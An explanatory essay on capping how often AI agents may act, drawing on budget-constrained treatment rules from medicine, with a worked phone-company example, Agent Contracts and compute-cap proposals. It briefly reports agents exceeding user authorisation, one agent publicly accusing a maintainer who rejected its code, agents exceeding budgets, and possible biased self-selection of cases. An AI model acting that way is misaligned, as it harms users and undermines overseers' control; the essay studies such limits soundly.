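# Limiting how often an AI system may act: what budget-constrained treatment rules teach

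## Background: treatment rules, budgets and caps on AI systems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that reads a request and uses software tools to carry it out, for example by looking things up or changing files, orders or customer accounts. Working hours mostly don't limit an agent as they would a person, so it could act far more often than the people responsible for it want. Someone then has to set a limit, and a person or a program has to decide which occasions to use it on. Statisticians and economists have a well-developed method for a similar problem in medicine and social policy, where a clinic or a ministry can afford to treat only some of the people who would benefit. How far the method applies to AI systems depends on a few assumptions that are fairly harmless in a clinic but much less so elsewhere.

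Limits of this kind already exist. In August 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said in the Federal Register (2025) that some researchers were submitting large numbers of grant applications, partly written with AI tools, and that this could strain its reviewers. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher per calendar year, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. The cap applies to researchers rather than to the software they use, and the agency says few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year.

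Agents also do things nobody asked for. In the 6,864 test runs reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorised 19.2% of the time, with hardly any difference between low and high reasoning effort. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, includes a case in which a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's proposed change because an AI wrote it. The agent then looked the maintainer up and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. A cap would not have prevented that post, but it can limit the total number of oversteps. If the 19.2% rate held in real work, which a benchmark can't establish, 1,000 delegated tasks would lead to about 192 oversteps and 300 tasks to about 58. Proposed caps vary widely. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) writes limits on resources and running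 time into an agent's terms of work, while *The Controllability Trap* (2026) recommends a ceiling on irreversible consequences for military agents.

### Potential outcomes, rules and budgets

Take one patient and one yes-or-no treatment. The patient has two potential outcomes: $Y_1$, what would happen with the treatment, and $Y_0$, what would happen without it. Only one of them ever comes about, so nobody can observe the difference for a single patient. Researchers can, however, estimate the average difference among patients who look alike on whatever somebody recorded beforehand, such as age, income or distance to the clinic. With $W$ for those recorded characteristics, the gain from acting is

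$$B(w) = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid W = w].$$

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect.

*Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (Montoya, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses trial data on 1,189 people who were starting HIV treatment in the Nyanza region of Kenya. Some were randomly assigned to get 400 Kenyan shillings for coming to clinic visits on time, and the rest got the usual education and counselling. Success meant staying in care for the whole year and having the virus suppressed at the end of it. The cash raised the probability of success by 9.9 percentage points on average, but the estimated gain differed between groups. It was about 7 points for people who worked for wages, were not self-employed and did not have to walk more than 5 km to the clinic, and about 25 points for self-employed people without wage work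 who did have to walk that far.

A treatment rule is a function $d$ that maps a patient's characteristics to 1 (treat) or 0 (don't). Some rules return a probability instead, which helps when several patients tie for the last available place. The value of a rule is $\mathbb{E}[Y_d]$, the average outcome if the rule were applied to the whole population. With no limit on treatment, the best rule is to treat whenever $B(w)$ is above zero. In the Kenyan data, every group had a positive estimated gain, so following this rule would mean paying everybody, which a health service may not be able to afford.

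Hence the budget. The formulation that Montoya and colleagues use comes from the biostatisticians Alexander Luedtke and Mark van der Laan, in *Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings* (2016): choose the rule with the highest value, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[d(W)] \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest share of the population that can receive the treatment. The constraint holds on average. A rule with $\kappa = 0.3$ treats 30% of people in the long run, and on a given day it may treat somewhat more or fewer. A cap on an AI system may well be a hard count (300 a day and not one more), which is a slightly different thing.

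Under a budget, treating one patient means not treating another, so a planner has to coordinate decisions across the whole population, as *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules under Capacity Constraints* points out. Without a budget, the planner could decide each case by looking at that patient alone. The standard answer, given in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026), is to treat people in decreasing order of estimated gain until the budget runs out. This is equivalent to treating everyone whose estimated gain exceeds some cutoff above zero. Applying the rule still requires only one person's characteristics at a time, which is why *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) calls rules of this type individualized. The coordination happens entirely through the choice of cutoff, which requires knowing beforehand roughly how gains are distributed across the cases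 to come.

### What "dynamic" means here

Much of this literature goes under the name "optimal dynamic treatment rules". Here "dynamic" often means only that the treatment depends on the person's characteristics, while a "static" rule treats everyone alike. The term misleads people because it sounds like a plan that unfolds over time.

*Optimal Dynamic Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings* (Luedtke and van der Laan, 2015) defined a dynamic treatment rule as one that assigns treatments to individuals based on their measured characteristics. The journal version, published a year later, has the same abstract with "individualized" in place of "dynamic". The paper's data have a single time point. Each person has some characteristics, receives the treatment or not, and has an outcome.

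Other papers do use "dynamic" to refer to time. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines a dynamic regime as a sequence of rules, one per decision point, each of which can use the patient's full history up to that point. In its simulated example with two decision points, the estimated regime treats at the first if a measurement is below 204, and at the second if a new measurement is below 312.

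The ambiguity matters for AI systems because an agent's occasions to act arrive one after another, and a rule called "dynamic" may not be designed for such a queue. The single-decision version does not handle it. The many-stage version doesn't quite handle it either, because it follows one patient through several treatments, whereas under a cap many different cases share one budget. Work that combines stages with budgets is recent. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) credits a 2025 paper by Sakaguchi with extending the many-stage setting to budgets that cover several periods.

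### From patients to occasions

The parts of the medical problem have fairly natural counterparts. The right-hand column uses a phone company whose AI agent handles customers' fault reports.

| In the clinic | For an AI system | At the phone company |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Occasion: a case in which the system could act or hold back | A fault report |
| Treatment | Action | The agent changes the customer's account itself |
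| Usual care | Holding back | The report waits for staff |
| Recorded characteristics | Information available before the action | The type of fault |
| Largest share treated | Cap | Largest number of account changes in a day |
| Clinician | Whoever or whatever picks the occasions | A manager, a separate program, or the agent |

The bottom row fits least well because an agent that chooses when to act is both the treatment being capped and the one that decides when to use it, whereas a clinician who applies a treatment rule is separate from the treatment.

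The phone company is the example throughout, and it is invented but plausible. PYMNTS's *Telecom Companies Give AI Agents More Responsibility* (2026) describes what Nokia, Nvidia and the Dutch operator KPN already do with AI, what they are still testing, and where people stay in charge. The agent receives 1,000 fault reports a day, of four types.

| Type of report | Reports per day | Gain from acting, in points per report |
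|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 8 |
| B | 200 | 5 |
| C | 400 | 2 |
| D | 300 | −1 |

A point is one unit of the outcome the company cares about, such as a score that combines how fast the fault goes away with how often the account ends up wrong. Each gain is the average difference, within a fault type, between having the agent act and waiting for a human. The minus 1 for type D means that customers with that fault do slightly better, on average, if they wait for a human, not that the agent damages their accounts.

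### Existing work that comes close

No published work seems to apply budget-constrained treatment rules to a cap on an AI system's own actions, though several papers from 2026 cover parts of this topic.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) estimate treatment effects without a budget. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, they decided at random, with equal odds, whether a second, stronger model would review the proposal first. They then estimated how the review affected the final result. The gains depended on the kind of call. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For time and calculation tools taken together, the estimated gain was 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Estimates like these are needed to set a cutoff. But the treatment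 is a check on the agent rather than an action by it, and reviews are unlimited, so there is no need to choose which ones to give up.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) studies a budget without treatment effects. It limits how many clarifying questions an agent may ask a customer. Across four customer-service settings, including telecom support, a limit of one to three questions per task cut a measure of customer effort by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward that agents earned with unlimited questions. These results are encouraging for caps in general. However, the limit applies to each task separately, so unused questions can't be moved to another conversation, and nobody has to rank conversations against each other.

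*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes the cutoff and cites the general result that the budget sets it. In the paper's setting, an algorithm flags people who may need a service, and people then choose whether to request it. Suppose each of 100 people requests the service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if flagged. With 40 places, the best policy flags the top 60 people, which fills the places exactly. With 10 places, it flags only the top 30, because places go to requesters at random and a longer list would crowd out those who need the service most. The scarce resource is the human service, and the AI system only flags people.

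Three more papers are less closely related. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices each of an agent's actions relative to a safe default and allows the action only if the remaining reserve covers the price. The safe default plays the role of $Y_0$, but the price measures risk, not gain, so an early, nearly pointless action can use up reserve that a valuable one needs later. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes autonomy as "a budgeted privilege" and weighs a plan's expected value against money, failures and human attention, with weights that each organisation must choose. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) makes the budget itself the treatment, in a randomised experiment that compares coding agents told their spending limit with agents given a neutral sentence of the same length.

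### What the medical method takes for granted

Estimating gains from data requires technical assumptions, for instance that every kind of patient had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. Four other assumptions concern the situation itself, and all four are less likely to hold when the cap is on an AI system.

The cases are exogenous, meaning that they arise independently of the rule and of earlier treatments. Luedtke and van der Laan treat patients arriving at a clinic as independent draws from the same population, and paying one patient to keep an appointment does not produce another patient. An agent that changes a customer's account, however, may well produce another fault report. Sawarni and colleagues had to account for a similar effect in their setting, where a review can change how many more tool calls the agent makes, and therefore how many occasions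 there are for review.

One assumption is that treating one case does not affect the others. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and Wang and Tom give vaccination as the standard example, because one person's vaccine also protects the neighbours. At the phone company, interference is almost unavoidable. Each report the agent handles shortens the queue for staff, so the remaining customers wait less and the gain from acting on their reports shrinks. AI agents can also make other customers wait longer. The Korean news report *고객님, AI세요?* ("Customer, are you an AI?"; 안, 2026) describes how the country's three mobile operators and the internet company Naver began to restrict service calls from customers' AI agents. One complaint was that the agents asked repeated or needless questions, and other customers had to wait.

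The medical papers assume that whoever allocates the treatment wants what the planner wants. They barely discuss this assumption, since an analyst computes the rule and the clinic applies it. Chan and colleagues allow for people deviating from the rule, but only by chance. In their model, a flagged patient asks for the service with a certain probability. Random noise is a poor model of an agent that chooses what to report, because the agent might deviate in a consistent direction, for example towards faults that are quick to close.

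Finally, a treatment budget reflects real scarcity. Cash transfers in Kenya cost money that a clinic may not have. One more account change costs the phone company almost nothing, and the company caps the agent because it worries about what the agent might do. This may be the most awkward of the four differences, because if the gains in the table already counted every possible harm, the company would do best with no cap, only an instruction to leave type D to the staff. A cap helps only if the estimates leave out some harms, such as rare but severe mistakes, or errors that the agent repeats across hundreds of accounts before anyone notices.

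## Choosing what to count: actions, money or computing power

A manager at the phone company who worries about the agent's rarer mistakes could write "no more than 300 a day" but would still have to say 300 of what. This question hardly came up in the Kenyan clinics, because each cash transfer was the same size. An agent's work doesn't come in natural units. Clearing one fault report may take a single change to a customer's account or a dozen, and the agent may read three pages of records first or three thousand. The company would ideally count harm, but nobody can count harm in advance. It has to count something that rises and falls with harm, preferably something the agent can't get around by dividing up its work differently.

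### Totals, rates and weights

A cap can limit the total number of actions or their rate, and the two guard against different accidents. Suppose a software update makes the agent put every customer on the wrong tariff, and staff notice after two hours. If the only cap is 9,000 account changes a month, the agent could in principle make all 9,000 in that time. With a cap of 20 an hour, it could make only 40. But 20 an hour adds up to 14,400 in a 30-day month, so an hourly cap does little to limit an error that nobody notices. A daily cap of 300 keeps the 30-day total to 9,000 and also prevents the agent from making all those changes within two hours, though it limits short bursts less tightly than the hourly cap.

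A cap can also count every action once or give riskier actions more weight. Say the company counts a line reset as 1, a tariff change as 3, and the release of a customer's phone number, which may then go to somebody else, as 50. A cap of 300 points a day allows 300 resets, 100 tariff changes or 6 released numbers, whereas a flat cap of 300 would allow 300 released numbers. In the notation of treatment rules, the constraint changes from $\mathbb{E}[d(W)] \le \kappa$ to

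$$\mathbb{E}[c(W)\,d(W)] \le \kappa,$$

where $c(W)$ is the weight of acting on a case with characteristics $W$. The best rule then ranks cases by gain per unit of weight, not by gain alone. The trouble is that someone has to choose the weights. If releasing a number is really ten times as risky as the company assumed, the cap lets through ten times the risk the company had in mind, and nothing in the daily count shows it.

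### Counting actions

A program can check a plain count of actions before each new one, an outside auditor can understand it, and budget-constrained treatment rules already use it. But the count depends on what qualifies as one action. *Beyond Code Generation* points out that programmers can split or merge commits (saved sets of changes to a program), and that an agent can raise its count of proposed changes by making many small ones. A cap instead rewards combining many changes into one action. For example, "Apply this discount to every customer in the north" could count as a single action. The company needs a definition with a fixed size, such as all the changes to one customer's account in response to one fault report.

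The stage at which one counts also makes a large difference. The same paper cites research on more than 100,000 software developers, in which autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. It therefore proposes counting only "production-qualified" changes, those that have passed every check their type of change requires. This makes sense as a measure of benefit but would be a poor unit for a cap, because an agent could submit any number of failing changes without reaching the cap, and each would still take a reviewer's time.

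Another option is to count only irreversible actions. The company can correct a wrong tariff next week, but it can't easily get a phone number back once another customer has it. *The Controllability Trap* recommends a ceiling of this kind for military agents, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a reason to treat such actions separately: computers traditionally stop a program only after it has exceeded a limit, and by then an agent may have done something irreversible. Foster also notes that an agent in an unfamiliar environment often has to find out whether an action is reversible while it is already acting, so the count will probably miss some. The count also ignores harm that builds up from reversible actions, such as 200 wrong tariffs that somebody has to find before the company can correct them.

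### Money, tokens and running time

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two of the four agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They carried on for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. Almost any cap on money or running time would have stopped them, but a cap on account changes or irreversible actions would not have, because the agents weren't changing anything. The best argument for capping resources is that it catches activity nobody thought to define as an action.

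Resource use is a poor measure of harm. Releasing a phone number may take one short command, while politely explaining a bill takes hundreds of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A spending cap also loosens when prices fall, since the same sum buys twice as much activity at half the price per token. A limit on running time has a similar flaw, because a system can take more actions per hour on faster hardware.

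A token cap doesn't depend on prices, but it restricts some kinds of work more than others. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study from Northeastern University that compared five models on equally hard problems in four programming languages. Token use varied substantially with the language, partly because agents kept writing code that didn't compile in the languages they handled less well. So a token cap restricts unfamiliar work most, which may or may not be the risky work. A program also gets the token count for a model call only after the call ends, as Ye and Tan explain, so it can block the next call but can't stop a single large one from exceeding the cap.

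Resource caps can also stop a job halfway. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that stays within its spending cap but uses all of it without producing anything usable. The paper proposes that once an agent has spent a good deal without saving a result, it may only take actions that produce one, such as a draft or a partial record. At the phone company, an agent that runs out of tokens after cancelling an old tariff and before starting the new one could leave a customer without service. A cap on whole actions avoids this problem, as do standard treatment rules, under which a patient either gets the treatment or doesn't.

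### Agent Contracts: several limits at once

Since every unit misses something, it is tempting to cap several at once. Ye and Tan work this out in their Agent Contracts framework of January 2026. A contract has seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

| Part | What it fixes | At the phone company (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $I$, input | What the agent receives | One fault report and the customer's account |
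| $O$, output | Form of the result and lowest acceptable quality | A corrected account and a note on what changed |
| $S$, skills | Tools and knowledge the agent may use | Line tests and tariff changes, but no refunds |
| $R$, resources | Most it may consume of each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to other programs, $5 |
| $T$, time | Start and longest duration | Ten minutes |
| $\Phi$, success criteria | Weighted conditions that must add up to a threshold | The line works and the customer confirms it |
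| $\Psi$, termination | Events that end the contract in any case | A limit runs out, or staff cancel |

The resource part is a vector, meaning a list of separate limits. For each resource $i$, the amount consumed up to time $t$ has to stay within its own budget:

$$c_i(t) \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Leftover money can't buy extra tokens, and exhausting any one resource ends the contract. A monitor measures how close an agent is to its limits by taking the largest share used of any of them, including time. An agent that has used 40% of its tokens, 90% of its calls and 30% of its time is at 90%. The agent can see these figures and adjust, which makes them budgets in Foster's sense. Foster describes a budget as something the agent has to reason about, while a limit applies regardless of what a program is for. Knowing the budget doesn't always keep an agent within it, and Ye and Tan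 cite earlier work in which models often exceeded a tight token budget given in their instructions.

A contract covers one task, so a thousand contracts at $5 each would still allow $5,000 a day. The framework handles this through a rule about delegation. When an agent passes parts of its work to sub-agents, their budgets together may not exceed its own:

$$\sum_i R_i \le R_{\text{parent}}.$$

Without the rule, an agent with 100,000 tokens could start ten helpers with 100,000 each. Tripathi and colleagues propose a similar rule: a budget can only narrow as work passes from one agent to the next. The phone company could therefore write one parent contract for the day and a smaller one for each fault report. The parent agent would then have to divide the budget, and Ye and Tan offer three ways: in proportion to how complex each task looks, equally, or according to what the sub-agents request.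 They suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and returning unused amounts to a common pool. None of the three methods takes account of the gain from acting, which a treatment rule would use.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. In the largest, one agent wrote code and another tested it on 70 programming problems. The agents did every problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract gave them 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds, and prompts that showed how much was left. Without it, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, and made the variance 525 times smaller. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a real loss is quite possible.

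The token cap cannot have produced the saving. With that average and variance, no run under contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none came near the cap of 50,000. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and model calls, from the prompts, or from some combination of these.

Another experiment tested the delegation rule, with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer working on 50 topics under a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total, which is unsurprising because the software checks the sum when it hands them out. Agents could still exceed their own budgets, and one that had 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times smaller under contract, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, the variance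 was 1.4 times smaller.

The remaining two experiments examined the effects of tighter limits. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds, 76% with a little reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. They ran out of time on 26%, 14% and 10% of the puzzles, respectively. If a timeout counted as a failure, timeouts made up most of the failures in every setting, and the time limit may have hurt performance more than the lack of reasoning. In 24 crisis communication exercises, a quality threshold combined with a limit on rounds cut token use by 23%, with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything. Limiting rounds, which are about the simplest thing to count, may well explain the savings both here and in the coding experiment.

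### Human attention and the autonomy budget

If a member of staff has to approve every account change and takes two minutes over each, ten hours of staff time a day allow 300 changes. The cap therefore depends on how many staff are available. *Beyond Code Generation* argues that software development is often short of this kind of attention. Companies budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to check what the AI produces.

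The number of approvals probably tracks harm more closely than the number of tokens does, because a person can stop a bad action, but only if they look at it. Counting approvals doesn't distinguish careful reading from reflexive clicking, and the paper warns that a low cost of checking may only mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

The paper's "autonomy budget", from September 2026, treats human attention as one of three budgets, next to money and risk. It chooses the plan $p$ for a task that maximises

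$$\mathbb{E}[V(p)] - \lambda\, C(p) - \mu\, \mathbb{E}[L(p)] - \nu\, H(p),$$

where $V$ is the value of work that passes its checks, $C$ the money spent, $L$ the loss if something fails and $H$ the human attention used. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\nu$ say how much each of these matters, and mandatory security rules apply whatever the weights are.

In this example, an agent handles one fault report. The numbers are invented, money is left out and $\mu$ is set to 1. If the agent acts alone, the value is 5 points and the expected loss is 2, for a score of 3. If a member of staff checks first, the expected loss falls to 0.4, but the check takes two minutes, so the score is $4.6 - 2\nu$. Checking is better as long as a minute of staff time, $\nu$, is worth less than 0.8 points. On a busy day it may be worth more, and the agent would then skip the check. That may give the company the best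 total score, but a manager who introduced the checks for safety might not expect it.

The paper calls these three quantities budgets, and a diagram shows them as boundaries, but the formula only applies a penalty for each unit used, which does not limit the total. If 5,000 fault reports arrive instead of 1,000 and each is worth a two-minute check, the formula approves all 5,000 checks, even if there are too few staff to do them. Somebody has to raise the penalty $\nu$ until demand fits, which requires knowing roughly what cases are coming. A treatment rule needs the same knowledge to set its cutoff. The paper proposes the autonomy budget for others to test and reports no trial of it.

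### Computing power

A government that wants to limit the most capable AI systems can't define an action for every company that uses them. Two proposals from 2025 instead count computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on both the total computation and the rate of computation, to keep AI systems from becoming too powerful or too fast. The chapter *How to not build AGI* sets the total at $10^{27}$ operations for all the computation that goes into a model's output, mostly training, and the rate at $10^{20}$ operations per second for running a system. The practical argument for limiting computation is that AI chips are scarce, expensive and extremely hard to make, whereas software crosses borders at almost no cost, and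 that auditors can count operations with little ambiguity once good rules exist.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a possible treaty led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's limits are far lower.

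| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above $10^{27}$ operations | Above $10^{24}$, or $10^{23}$ for further training of an existing model |
| Reporting or monitoring | Above $10^{25}$ | From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ |
| Running a system | At most $10^{20}$ per second, with reports above $10^{18}$ | No ceiling on running existing models |

When Aguirre wrote, no AI system had needed as many as $10^{27}$ operations, so the cap would not have affected existing systems. The treaty's ban starts below the number of operations that some of those systems took. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$. The essay estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model reach $10^{18}$ operations per second, so a rate of $10^{20}$ would take roughly 100,000 chips working as one system.

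Counting operations still requires rules about which ones belong to a model. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* trace back every computation that could have changed an output, stopping where a person made a significant change to the input. For a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further for a purpose, the count includes the operations that went into the original model, the extra training and the data for that training. For a distilled model, a smaller one that learns from a larger one's outputs, it includes the training of both. So a developer who uses $8 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a large model and $3 \times 10^{26}$ to train a small one distilled from it has to report $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ for the small one, which is over the cap even though neither training run was.

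The rule for failed attempts is looser. Models that people train and then discard on their own judgement don't count. A developer could train ten models at $9 \times 10^{26}$ each, keep the best, and report a tenth of the computing power it used.

Scher and colleagues use a different definition because they want to stop existing models from improving. Any training of a model that predates the treaty is subject to the lower limit of $10^{23}$ operations. The treaty leaves training below $10^{22}$ operations unrestricted, which is about what 16 H100 chips can do in a week. For medium-sized models, between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, the draft article requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, although the notes to the same article refer to reporting without approval.

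Neither proposal treats operations as a good measure of danger. Aguirre calls computing power a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they count operations instead. They also point to arms control, where numerical caps avoid disputes over what qualitative wording means. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for instance, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

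The relation between computing power and capability also changes over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take less than $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, and people whom nobody monitors could then train a model as capable as the best one the treaty now permits. The requirement can also fall suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

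Both proposals deal with this by allowing the limit on computation to change. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that their systems were safe. Aguirre concedes that computation might one day become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate risks or capabilities directly. The treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, agrees to keep it. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because the thresholds would soon fall to the level of ordinary consumer computers. They also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, which is a much more intrusive measure than a cap on computation.

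Even a well-adjusted ceiling doesn't determine which uses should get the computation. Both proposals mainly limit each training run or system separately, and they don't limit how many can run at once. This is like setting a maximum dose per patient without limiting the number of patients, so nobody has to rank one use against another. The treaty makes exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and someone would have to judge which uses qualify. Aguirre also describes chips that perform only a licensed amount of computation before they need new permission. That would come closer to a budget, but someone would still have to decide who gets the licences.

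For now, AI companies make these choices themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how a company allocates its computing power, along with how much of its AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee its agents. Outsiders could then see the allocation, but not whether it is a good one.

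### Limits on use and limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow. In a commentary on the statement, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) took it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a limit that rises only after a developer has shown safeguards is still a limit, but a lot depends on who judges the safeguards.

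The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that this is much better than counting computation alone, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from getting more out of the same computation. A perplexity limit would capture such gains without having to be lowered every year. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He welcomed shared measures and called this one an excellent research tool, but wrote that a complete scheme would have to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

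A limit on capability restricts what a system could do on any occasion, so it leaves no budget to allocate. It suits harms that a single action could cause, where even a cap of one action a day would be too high. It does little about a system with modest capabilities that makes the same small mistake 10,000 times, but a cap on use helps there. Some limits restrict neither capability nor the amount of use. For example, Landymore reports that Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which restricts only when that use may begin.

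The phone company can use parts of both approaches. It can remove the agent's tool for releasing phone numbers, which is a small limit on capability, and leave those cases to staff. The remaining changes are similar enough in risk to count equally. Everything the agent does to one account for one fault report would count as a single action.

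## Ranking the occasions and spending the cap on the best

Suppose the phone company starts with a cap of 200 account changes a day, one for every five reports. The table of gains makes it fairly obvious that the company should act on every type A report, then on type B reports until it reaches the cap. The formal derivation is still useful because the same few steps also show how much the company loses by having the cap, and they apply to actions that differ in cost.

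### Deriving the cutoff

A rule $d$ earns the gain $B(w)$ on the cases it treats and nothing on the rest, so its value is $\mathbb{E}[Y_0] + \mathbb{E}[d(W)B(W)]$. No rule can change the first term, which leaves the problem

$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}[d(W)\,B(W)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(W)] \le \kappa,$$

where $d(W)$ can be any probability from 0 to 1.

A Lagrange multiplier removes the competition between cases. Instead of forbidding treatments beyond the budget, the planner charges $\lambda$ points for each one and maximises

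$$\mathbb{E}[d(W)B(W)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[d(W)] - \kappa\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(W)\,(B(W) - \lambda)\big] + \lambda\kappa.$$

For a given $\lambda$ the last term is constant, and the planner can decide each case alone: treat if the gain exceeds the charge, don't if it falls short, and do either if the two are equal. What remains is to find the charge at which the treatments just use up the budget. This is

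$$\eta = \inf\{t : P(B(W) > t) \le \kappa\},$$

the lowest cutoff with no more than a share $\kappa$ of the cases above it. The planner then uses the cutoff $\tau = \max(\eta, 0)$. The zero matters only when the budget is generous. With a cap of 800, $\eta$ would be −1, and spending the whole budget would mean acting on 100 type D reports at a loss of 1 point each. With the cutoff at zero, those 100 actions go unused.

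No other rule within the budget can do better. If $d^*$ is the cutoff rule and $d$ is any rival, then

$$\mathbb{E}[dB] \le \mathbb{E}[d(B-\tau)] + \tau\kappa \le \mathbb{E}[d^*(B-\tau)] + \tau\kappa = \mathbb{E}[d^*B].$$

The first step holds because $d$ treats at most a share $\kappa$ of cases. The second holds because $d^*$ treats every case with a gain above $\tau$ and none with a gain below it. The last holds because $d^*$ treats exactly a share $\kappa$ whenever $\tau$ is above zero.

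In *Inferring Welfare Maximizing Treatment Assignment under Budget Constraints*, Bhattacharya and Dupas (2008; journal version 2012) derived this rule for a budget too small to treat everyone who would benefit and for gains that vary smoothly, so that ties don't arise. Their treatment was the offer of a heavily subsidised bed net in western Kenya, and the outcome was whether the household owned and used one. They estimated that choosing households by wealth, children and whether they had a bank account would raise use by about 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random, and by about 9 points compared with choosing by wealth alone. In *Optimal Individualized Treatments in Resource-Limited Settings*, Luedtke and van der Laan added the cutoff at zero and a way to handle ties.

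### Ties and lotteries

The phone company has ties all the time, because its gains take only four values. For 200 actions the cutoff is 5, which is exactly the gain for type B. The 100 type A reports lie above it, and 200 type B reports compete for the remaining 100 actions. The optimal rule settles this with a lottery in which each tied case has the probability

$$\frac{\kappa - P(B(W) > \tau)}{P(B(W) = \tau)} = \frac{0.2 - 0.1}{0.2} = 0.5.$$

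The agent therefore acts on all of type A and half of type B, for $100 \times 8 + 100 \times 5 = 1{,}300$ points a day. If it spread the 200 actions at random over all the reports, each would gain 2.3 points on average, for a total of 460. With no cap, the agent would do best to act on every report except those of type D, using 700 actions to gain 2,600 points.

Ties also arise in the Kenyan HIV trial, where three yes-or-no characteristics determine the estimated gains and divide the patients into eight groups. The group with the smallest gain makes up 21.7% of the patients. Montoya and colleagues point out that if the budget covers 90% of patients, this group has to share what remains after the other seven receive the cash. By the formula, each member then has about a 54% chance of receiving it. If the budget covers only 10%, everyone who walks more than 5 km to the clinic receives the cash.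 They make up 7.3% of the patients, and the remaining budget gives self-employed people without wage work who live nearer about a 9% chance each.

Without a lottery, a rule has to act on all type B reports or none of them. Under a cap of 200, the best such rule acts on all 200 type B reports and no type A reports, for 1,000 points, even though type A reports have the most to gain. Under a cap of 100, it would act only on type A reports, so raising the cap from 100 to 200 would make the agent stop acting on type A altogether.

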